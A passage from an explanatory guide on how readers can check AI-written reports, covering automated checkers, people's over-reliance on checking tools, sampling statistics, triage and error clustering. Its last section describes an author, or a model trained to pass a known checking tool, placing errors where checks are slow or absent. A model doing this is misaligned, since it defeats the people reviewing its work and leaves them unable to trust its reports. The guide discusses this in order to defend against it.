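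*SpanUQ* (2026) describes the same weakness in a system that marks uncertain passages. When a model repeats the same false claim every time, comparing its answers makes the claim look reliable. Using the probabilities a model assigns to its own words is quicker because it needs only one answer, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes an unsupported cooking procedure that produced no useful warning because the model had assigned high probabilities to its words throughout.

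The remaining option is to ask a second model to find faults in the report. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models as reviewers and found that they caught 12.1 percent of the errors, or 22.2 percent when the prompt told them to verify the content. They were best at catching invalid statistical claims, and neither noticed any case where the text reversed a trend. Newer models would probably do better, but a request to review a report may still produce general comments unless it also asks for each claim to be checked.

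A second model also adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people, Claude Sonnet and Gemini on 3,957 questions. On a scale from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (errors that coincide exactly), the overlap was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and a model. The team had picked tasks that models found hard, and neither model was checking the other's writing, so the figures may not apply exactly to reports. But they suggest that a model from another company provides a less independent check than a person does.

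### What people stop checking

If software highlights 30 of the 200 claims in a report, the reader may check those carefully and skim the other 170, assuming that the software found no problems with them. The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments with medical images. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reviews experiments in which software that correctly marked a cancer helped people find it. When the software failed to mark a cancer, people missed more cancers than they did without software.

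Software help can work better when people make their own judgment first. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained student volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms, one in ten of which showed a cancer. In an experiment with 20 participants, people missed fewer cancers if they examined the image and gave an answer before the software's marks appeared, and they raised no more false alarms. In another experiment, people could choose whether to see the marks after their first look, and they asked for them on only 34 percent of the images. They missed 32 percent of the cancers, compared with 26 percent when the marks appeared automatically, but raised far fewer false alarms.

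By analogy, a reader should list doubtful claims before turning on the highlights, and then always look at the highlights. One reason for caution is an eye-tracking study, cited by Kunar, in which people covered less of an image on the first look if they knew that software would follow.

Patterson and Kunar then replaced the marks with a message beside the image, in four experiments with 36 to 39 students each. The students still relied too much on the message. They missed fewer cancers when it was definite and appeared only as a warning, rather than on every image to indicate whether a cancer was present. This is a reason to distrust checking tools that put a green tick beside every claim they haven't flagged.

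Proofreading is closer to checking a report. In a University of Pittsburgh experiment described in *Beware the spelling checker*, 33 students corrected a one-page business letter, about half of them with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar tools. Students with higher verbal test scores averaged five errors without the software and 16 with it. Students with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. The groups were small, and inattention to unmarked text explains at most part of the difference. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that some students also changed correct phrases because the software had flagged them.

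None of these experiments used factual claims in a long report, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The experiments on factual claims tested how people react to a verdict, which is slightly different. Jain and colleagues showed different parts of their checker's output to separate groups of about 72 people. One group saw only the search results and quoted evidence, without the verdict. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, this group did better than people working alone when the verdict was right (79.3 percent against 71.3 percent) and no worse when it was wrong.

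People who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict were right 84 to 86 percent of the time when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. In a later round, after many participants had practised, seeing the evidence alone no longer helped, and the full display with a confidence score made participants less accurate on the hard sentences.

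Shi and colleagues found a similar loss on a wider range of tasks, with 416 participants. When Sonnet's own answer was wrong, groups of three people working alone were right 36.7 percent of the time, while groups choosing from three answers Sonnet suggested were right 20.6 percent of the time. With a method that used Gemini to break the task into parts, the share fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also agreed with the models more often when the models were right. An average score can therefore hide the loss of the corrections people are there to make. The team didn't assign people to the conditions in a way that isolates the cause, but the pattern fits the DeepMind experiments.

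*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants received chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so some may already have been suspicious.

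A larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found that people spent more time on an answer when it had references, but found no evidence that they noticed invalid ones. They may not have spent the extra time opening the references.

Showing people the model's confidence has had mixed effects on their behaviour and has not clearly improved accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, randomly assigned 192 people to four groups and gave each person eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no confidence information, and the others saw a single score, a score for each step of the argument, or uncertain words shaded red.

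| Measure | No marks | Single score | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | no clear change | 31.8% | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no clear change | 24.7% | no clear change |
| Final answer right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, and scoring the steps made them less likely to open a source. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people found the step scores informative enough to replace outside checking. The answers came from a small, older model, and better confidence scores might have helped more. Even so, readers should treat such marks as a list of places to look, since they contain no evidence about the claim.

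### Four decisions for a person

Some decisions can't be left to software because they depend on what somebody meant. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, November 2026) proposes a framework for checking AI-produced research that reserves these decisions for a person. The framework was partly a response to OpenAI's release of 719 mathematics manuscripts the month before, far more than human referees could read in a reasonable time.

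The framework starts from a problem with any automatic check. To test a claim, an AI first has to turn it into something a program can run, such as a formal statement or a statistical script. The program may then run correctly but confirm a slightly different claim. For example, software checking "sales rose 8 percent" in the invented supermarket report might confirm the figure for total sales when the reader needs sales at stores that were open in both years.

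The person makes decisions at four points.

- Before any tool runs, the person states the claims, says what would count as confirming them, and settles any wording that the software must not interpret for itself.
- After the tools have run, the person reviews how the software interpreted each claim. If it chose the wrong meaning, the person restates the claim and starts again.
- An audit then lists every mismatch between a claim and the test of it. For each one, the person decides whether to retry, accept the result with a label, openly change the claim, or stop and record that the check failed.
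- At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts, decides what to change in the paper, and confirms any borderline entries in the record of who did what.

The software has to finalize the list of claims at the start, so that it can't later replace a hard claim with an easier one. It also has to translate each test back into a plain sentence, so the person can compare it with the original claim. When a claim has two meanings that could lead to different verdicts, the software tests both.

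The framework sends a claim to a person if the claim had two meanings, the back-translation matches only partly, the tools disagree, the result is inconclusive or negative, or the audit finds a serious mismatch. A claim needs less attention if tools that work on different principles have all proved it and the back-translations match exactly. Agreement between several AI models doesn't count as evidence that they tested the right claim, because they may all have misread it in the same way.

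The team tried the tools on two mathematical claims. One was that the maximum value of a function is 0.37. The actual maximum is 0.36788, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. The software tested both meanings and left the choice to the author.

This is a demonstration, and Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many errors the framework finds or how much time it takes. They also didn't run the audit on the example. The same AI wrote the tests for all the tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time, and the tools would then show no problem with it. The framework suits mathematics better than ordinary reports, where few claims have proofs. Even without the tools, a reader can use its rules for choosing claims. For example, they can write down what "sales" has to mean before looking up the figure, and put any claim with two plausible meanings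 near the top of the list.

### Questioning the model about its own report

Just as a magazine checker can ask the writer where a sentence came from, a reader can ask the model for the source of each claim and the exact passage that supports it. The passage is more useful because the reader can search for it on the cited page in seconds. The checker that Jain and colleagues built ran this search automatically, so people knew that every quotation came from the page. The display still carried a warning that the evidence could be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

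Without such a check, a source supplied by the model is hard to judge by eye. The system tested in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) often cited real references with details wrong, such as the journal, author names or identification number. Experts reading its answers rarely noticed, and one did only because the mistake was in the expert's own name. When they reviewed the answers again with a list of possible errors, invented details were among the problems they found most often. Specialists who publish papers also overlook bad references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compared citations from before and after language models came into use, and concluded that invented ones have entered the scientific record.

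Giving the model the documents helps, but doesn't make its answers reliable. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers about a supplied set of documents contained something that the documents didn't support. Google's NotebookLM, which attaches explicit citations, had such problems in two of its 15 answers, compared with ten of 25 for ChatGPT and Gemini combined. With so few answers, the difference could be chance. A typical faulty answer had several problems, much as errors cluster in newspaper stories.

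A reader can adapt Rolzhausen's question at *The Atlantic*, about what worries the author most, by asking the model which of its claims are least certain. The best evidence on whether a model can identify these claims comes from Shi and colleagues, who asked models to state their confidence in their answers. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73 percent of the time and Gemini 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models were answering separate questions, and nobody knows whether they sort the claims in their own reports equally well.

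If they do, it is worth asking the model which claims it is least certain of. Suppose a report has 200 claims, 20 of them wrong, and the model's confidence scores follow bell curves. At Sonnet's level, a list of its 12 least certain claims would include about four of the errors, whereas 12 claims picked at random would include about one. The other 16 or so errors would not be on the model's list.

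The wording of the request can distort the answer. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes tests in which models looked for language errors in short passages. GPT-4o reported one error in a passage when the prompt gave no number, and six when the prompt said there were six. Five of those six were trivial or not errors. On another passage, a Claude model's count fell from 11 errors to two after a prompt that mentioned two. Models don't always match the number in the prompt, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported two errors when told to expect five.

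A reader who asks for "the five weakest claims" may therefore get five whether the report has no weak claims or thirty. The reader would probably do better to ask the model to rank all the decisive claims from most to least doubtful and say what evidence would settle each one. The reader can then open the sources, starting at the top of the list, but should also check some of the claims ranked lowest.

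## What a partial check can prove: sampling, ranking and a worked two-hour example

At four minutes per claim, roughly the pace in the film-article study, a reader can check 30 claims in two hours. Suppose a report has 200 claims, four of them false, and the reader checks 30 and finds no errors. How reassuring this is depends on how the reader chose the 30, how often they miss an error in a claim they check, and how likely the report was to be sound before the check.

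### The chance of missing every error

In a random audit, an error escapes if it is among the 170 claims that the reader leaves unchecked. The first error has 170 chances in 200 of being there. If it is, 169 of the other 199 places are also unchecked, which gives the chance for the second error, and so on for all four:

(170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197) = 0.519

The audit therefore misses all four errors about 52 percent of the time. For n claims, f errors and b checks, the chance of missing every error is C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b). Here C(n, b) is the number of different sets of b claims that a reader could draw from n, and C(n − f, b) is the number of those sets that contain no errors.

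The formula assumes that the reader recognises every error they examine. If they overlook 30 percent of them, the chance of finding nothing rises to 64 percent. A miss rate that high may be realistic. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI reports on the specialists' own fields, including hidden test claims with known answers. Four-fifths of the test claims contained a planted error, and the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. Their accuracy reached 90.9 percent after four rounds of comparing the existing reasoning with evidence from AI agents.

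Auditors call this kind of failure nonsampling risk, and the PCAOB warns that it remains even if an auditor examines every item. A reader who checked all 200 claims, with a 30 percent chance of missing each error, would find all four errors only 24 percent of the time.

### How much to trust a report that passes

The reader wants to know how likely a report is to be sound once it has passed, which Bańka and Chudziak call the predictive value of a pass. Imagine 200 reports, of which 100 are sound and 100 contain four errors each. After a random audit of 30 claims in each report, all 100 sound reports pass, and so do about 52 of the flawed ones. Of the 152 that pass, 66 percent are sound. If the checker overlooks 30 percent of errors, 164 reports pass and 61 percent of those are sound.

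This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

predictive value of a pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the chance, before the check, that the report is sound, and q is the chance that an unsound report passes. The result depends heavily on p. If only one report in ten is sound, a pass raises the chance from 10 percent to just 18 percent. If "sound" means that none of a report's 200 claims is false, even one in ten may be too high. A reader may do better to define "sound" as having no false decisive claim.

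Whether 66 percent is good enough depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak accept a document when the predictive value is at least L ÷ (V + L), where V is the benefit of relying on a sound document and L is the loss from relying on an unsound one. At 66 percent, relying on the report makes sense only if the loss from an unsound report would be less than about twice the benefit of a sound one.

### Why length matters

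Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on artificial documents assembled from labelled claims in two fact-checking datasets, FEVEROUS and FEVER. They built 1,000 sound and 1,000 unsound documents for each setting and audited each one 20 times. When they checked five claims per document and each unsound document contained two errors, increasing the length from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of unsound documents that passed from 22 to 88 percent. The probability that a passing document was sound fell from 82 to 53 percent. Because half of the documents were sound, that was only about three percentage points better than the probability without any check.

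A reader has to check far more claims to keep the value steady. The first two rows of the table give Bańka and Chudziak's figures, and the third applies their formula to the 200-claim report. All three rows assume that half of the documents are sound.

| Claims | Errors if unsound | Checks for a value of 0.8 | Checks for a value of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 2 | 40 | 53 |
| 200 | 4 | 59 | 84 |

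At four minutes each, 59 checks take almost four hours and 84 take more than five and a half.

The value falls much less if longer documents also contain more errors. When a fifth of the claims were false at every length, it dropped only from 0.819 to 0.761. This may be closer to how models behave, since *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of contradictions in AI-written fiction, found that errors increased roughly in proportion to length. The steeper fall applies when a model pads the same few mistakes with more correct background.

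In factory inspection, the number of items in a random sample matters much more than the share of the batch it covers, according to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*. If 5 percent of the items are defective, a random sample of 20 contains no defective items 35.5 percent of the time when the batch has 1,000 items, and 35.8 percent of the time when the batch is infinitely large.

Both are right, because they answer different questions. Estimating what share of the claims is false takes about the same number of checks for a long report as for a short one, but ruling out a small, fixed number of errors requires checking a fixed share of the report, so the work grows with its length.

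Bańka and Chudziak's set-up leaves out much of what makes real reports difficult to check. None of the documents were AI-written, the checker never made a mistake, and every claim was equally important. The calculation also requires the number of errors in an unsound document, which a reader can only guess.

### Triage that works and triage that fails

Now suppose the reader shortlists 40 doubtful or important claims, and three of the four errors are among them. If the reader checks 30 of them at random, the chance of missing all three errors is (10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38), or 1.2 percent. The reader can't find the fourth error because it isn't on the list.

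If the shortlist contains none of the errors, the same 30 checks are certain to find nothing. A sound report would give the same result, so the reader can't tell whether the report is sound or the shortlist missed its errors.

A compromise is to check 20 claims from the shortlist and then ten at random from the remaining 180. With the good shortlist, the first 20 checks miss all three errors on it 11.5 percent of the time. When that happens, the ten random checks miss all four errors 79.4 percent of the time, so the whole plan finds nothing in 9.2 percent of cases. With the bad shortlist, only the random checks can find an error, and they find none 79.4 percent of the time.

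The table gives the chance of finding no error under each plan. The figures in brackets are for a reader who overlooks 30 percent of the errors examined.

| Plan | Shortlist holds three errors | Shortlist holds none |
|---|---|---|
| 30 random checks | 52% (64%) | 52% (64%) |
| 30 from the shortlist | 1% (10%) | 100% (100%) |
| 20 from the shortlist, 10 random | 9% (24%) | 79% (85%) |

If these were the only two possibilities and the reader never overlooked an error, checking only the shortlist would be the best plan for a reader at least 72 percent sure that the shortlist was good. The random audit would be best for a reader less than 39 percent sure, and the compromise would be best in between. Few readers have measured how good their shortlists are, so the compromise is a reasonable default.

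A shortlist based on the model's own confidence deserves some caution. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where software could mark every part of a long answer. The models' confidence often failed to separate right from wrong among the smallest parts, such as single numbers, but it could still help predict whether a whole line was correct. By analogy, asking a model for its weakest passages may work better than asking for its weakest claims.

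In the table, finding any error also counts as a success, though some errors matter far more than others. The PCAOB addresses this by having auditors examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and sample from the rest.

Suppose the report has 12 decisive claims and, if it is unsound, exactly one of them is false. The reader starts with a 50 percent chance that the report is sound and misses 30 percent of the errors in the claims they check. Checking all 12 takes 48 minutes, and a clean result raises the chance to 77 percent. Thirty random checks take the full two hours, and a clean result raises the chance only to 53 percent, because the sample has just a 15 percent chance of including the false claim. Checking the 12 first also leaves time for 18 random checks, but the 77 percent figure assumes that the reader has identified the decisive claims correctly.

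### Which claim to check next

Not every check takes four minutes. When claims differ in cost and difficulty, a reader can rank them with a simple score:

chance of error × cost if wrong × chance the check reveals it ÷ minutes

Most of this rule comes from the mathematics of searching. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) presents the proof that a person looking for one object hidden in a row of boxes will, on average, find it soonest by always opening the box with the highest chance of success per minute. The chance of success is the probability that the object is in the box multiplied by the probability of noticing it if it is there. Adding the harm an error would do makes the score a measure of harm prevented per minute. The proof doesn't cover that addition, but the reasoning is similar.

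The values below are invented. Cost is on a scale where 100 means that the reader makes the wrong decision.

| Claim | Chance of error | Cost if wrong | Chance check reveals it | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal conclusion | 20% | 100 | 40% | 20 | 0.40 |
| Quotation | 5% | 20 | 90% | 3 | 0.30 |
| Background date | 3% | 1 | 95% | 1 | 0.03 |

The causal conclusion ranks first, even though the check would miss an error there more than half the time. It could easily lose that place, since its score would fall to 0.20 if the check took 40 minutes. The date scores far lower, although it is the quickest to check. It would need to matter about ten times as much to match the quotation's score, as it might if it were a filing deadline.

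Scores change as the reader works. If the reader spends 20 minutes checking the causal conclusion and finds no error, the chance that it is false drops from 20 to 13 percent. An equally good second check would score 0.26, so the reader should turn to the quotation. In practice, rereading the same source would probably reveal less than the first reading, so a second check should use different evidence.

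The inputs are guesses, so small differences between scores mean little. The rule is most useful for stopping a reader from spending the first half-hour on background dates.

### What thirty clean checks show

Surgeons have the same difficulty when they report a series of operations without complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend dividing three by the number of cases to estimate the highest plausible complication rate. If thirty randomly chosen claims all prove true, the upper limit is therefore 10 percent false claims, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the rule applies only to 30 or more observations, so a two-hour check of thirty claims only just meets the minimum.

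An exact calculation for the 200-claim report gives a slightly lower limit. If 18 of its claims were false, the chance that 30 random checks would find none of them is less than 5 percent. The upper limit is therefore 17 false claims, or 8.5 percent. For a reader who overlooks 30 percent of errors, the limit is about 13 percent.

This is useful evidence that a report doesn't have a very high error rate, such as the 20 percent failure rate found among coding agents' claims, but poor evidence that it doesn't have four errors, because a report with four errors passes more than half the time. *Statistical Quality Control* warns against the "illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect."

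Checks from a shortlist can't support this kind of estimate, so under the compromise plan only the ten random checks count towards it. If none of the ten finds an error, as many as a quarter of the claims they were drawn from could still be false. The plan gives a better chance of finding errors but supports a much weaker statement about the claims left unchecked.

### When one error should widen the check

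An error in a random sample is evidence about the rest of the report. One false claim in a sample of 30 suggests about seven in the whole report, and the upper limit rises to 28, from 17 when no errors are found. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5 percent failure rate could accept no failures in a sample of 60, but not two or more. The example leaves a single failure to the auditor's judgement.

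Manufacturers often take a second sample when the first is inconclusive. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan for a batch of 1,000 parts, in which an inspector first tests 88. The inspector accepts the batch if at most one part is defective and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector tests another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain no more than four defective parts in total. This gives about the same protection as a single sample of 134, with less testing on average. Under a stricter arrangement, rejecting a batch means inspecting all of it and replacing every defective part.

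A reader should likewise decide in advance when to stop. Otherwise they may keep correcting errors and drawing fresh samples until one comes out clean, and each new sample is another chance for a flawed report to pass by luck. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) discusses this problem in legal work, where reviewers search a large collection for relevant documents. When they think they have found most of them, they sample the rest, and resume searching if the sample contains another relevant document. In a 200-claim report with 20 false claims, ten random checks find no false claims 34 percent of the time. A reader who allows three attempts will get at least one clean sample about 71 percent of the time.

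Election auditors ask whether errors could have changed the winner, which is a better question than whether there are any errors. The lecture notes *Auditing Elections* point out that a check of hand-marked ballots will probably find at least one misread ballot, which may not matter. Verified Voting (2022), an American election-security organisation, explains that a risk-limiting audit can stop once there is strong evidence for the reported result. If miscounting produced the wrong winner, the audit is very likely to lead to a full hand count.

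A reader can ask in the same way whether the errors could change the decision. But every ballot counts equally, whereas a single false claim can overturn a report's recommendation, so the kind of error matters as well as the number. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider the cause, and says fraud ordinarily calls for a broader look than an honest mistake. An invented quotation from a model need not involve intent to deceive, but whatever caused it may have caused others.

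The following rules are a reasonable adaptation, though nobody has tested them on AI reports.

- After a slip in a background detail, correct it, count it and carry on.
- If a number or finding belongs to a different study, check everything else the report takes from that source.
- If a quotation, source or piece of work is invented, check all the others of that kind or stop relying on them.
- If a decisive claim is false, stop relying on the conclusion until somebody has reworked the argument without it.
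- Two errors of any kind in 30 random checks suggest about 13 in the report, which is a reason to reject it or check it in full.

A checker loses little by rejecting an AI report, because the model can write another in minutes. But the new version needs its own check, since it may contain different errors.

### Errors that come in groups

Errors in AI text tend to cluster. The faulty answers in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* averaged between 1.5 and four unsupported statements, depending on the tool. Amit and colleagues altered parts of models' answers partway through and found that earlier errors made later ones more likely. Accuracy also declined somewhat as the answers grew longer. Their tasks were more rigid than a research report, where a wrong figure in one section doesn't necessarily affect the next.

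A reader who checks 30 claims at random misses all four errors 52 percent of the time, whether the errors are in one paragraph or spread across the report. Their location does matter if the reader picks whole sections, which is tempting because neighbouring claims often share a source. Suppose the report has 20 sections of ten claims, and all four errors are in one section. A reader who checks three random sections in full also checks 30 claims, but misses the errors 85 percent of the time.

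Once the reader has found an error, nearby claims and claims from the same source are more likely to be wrong too, so they move up the ranking.

### An author who can predict the check

The ranking rule assumes that the order of checking doesn't affect where the errors are. Lidbetter also considers an opponent who hides the object to keep the searcher looking for as long as possible. Suppose one box takes a minute to search and another takes four, and the searcher always recognises the object. The hider's best strategy is to use the slow box 80 percent of the time. The searcher should start with the slow box equally often, choosing at random so that the hider can't exploit a fixed order. An author who wanted to deceive a hurried reader would likewise put most of the falsehoods in claims that take a long time to check.

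Inspectors face a similar problem when the people they inspect can watch them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives formulas for how often to inspect. In the simplest case, an inspector has one inspection for two periods, and an offender loses as much by being caught as they would gain from a successful violation. The inspector should inspect in the first period only a third of the time, because doing so leaves the second period unguarded. An inspector who can publicly commit to a random schedule does better, because in the model the other side then obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

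A model writing a single report has no record of what its reader checks, so it has no such strategy. The problem could still arise without any intent if a team ran the same checks on every report and sent the failures back for revision, or if a developer trained a model to pass a known checking tool. Over time, more of the remaining errors would be ones the checks didn't cover. Even someone with a good ranking should therefore keep some of the two hours for random checks, and the draw should include claims that are slow to check.
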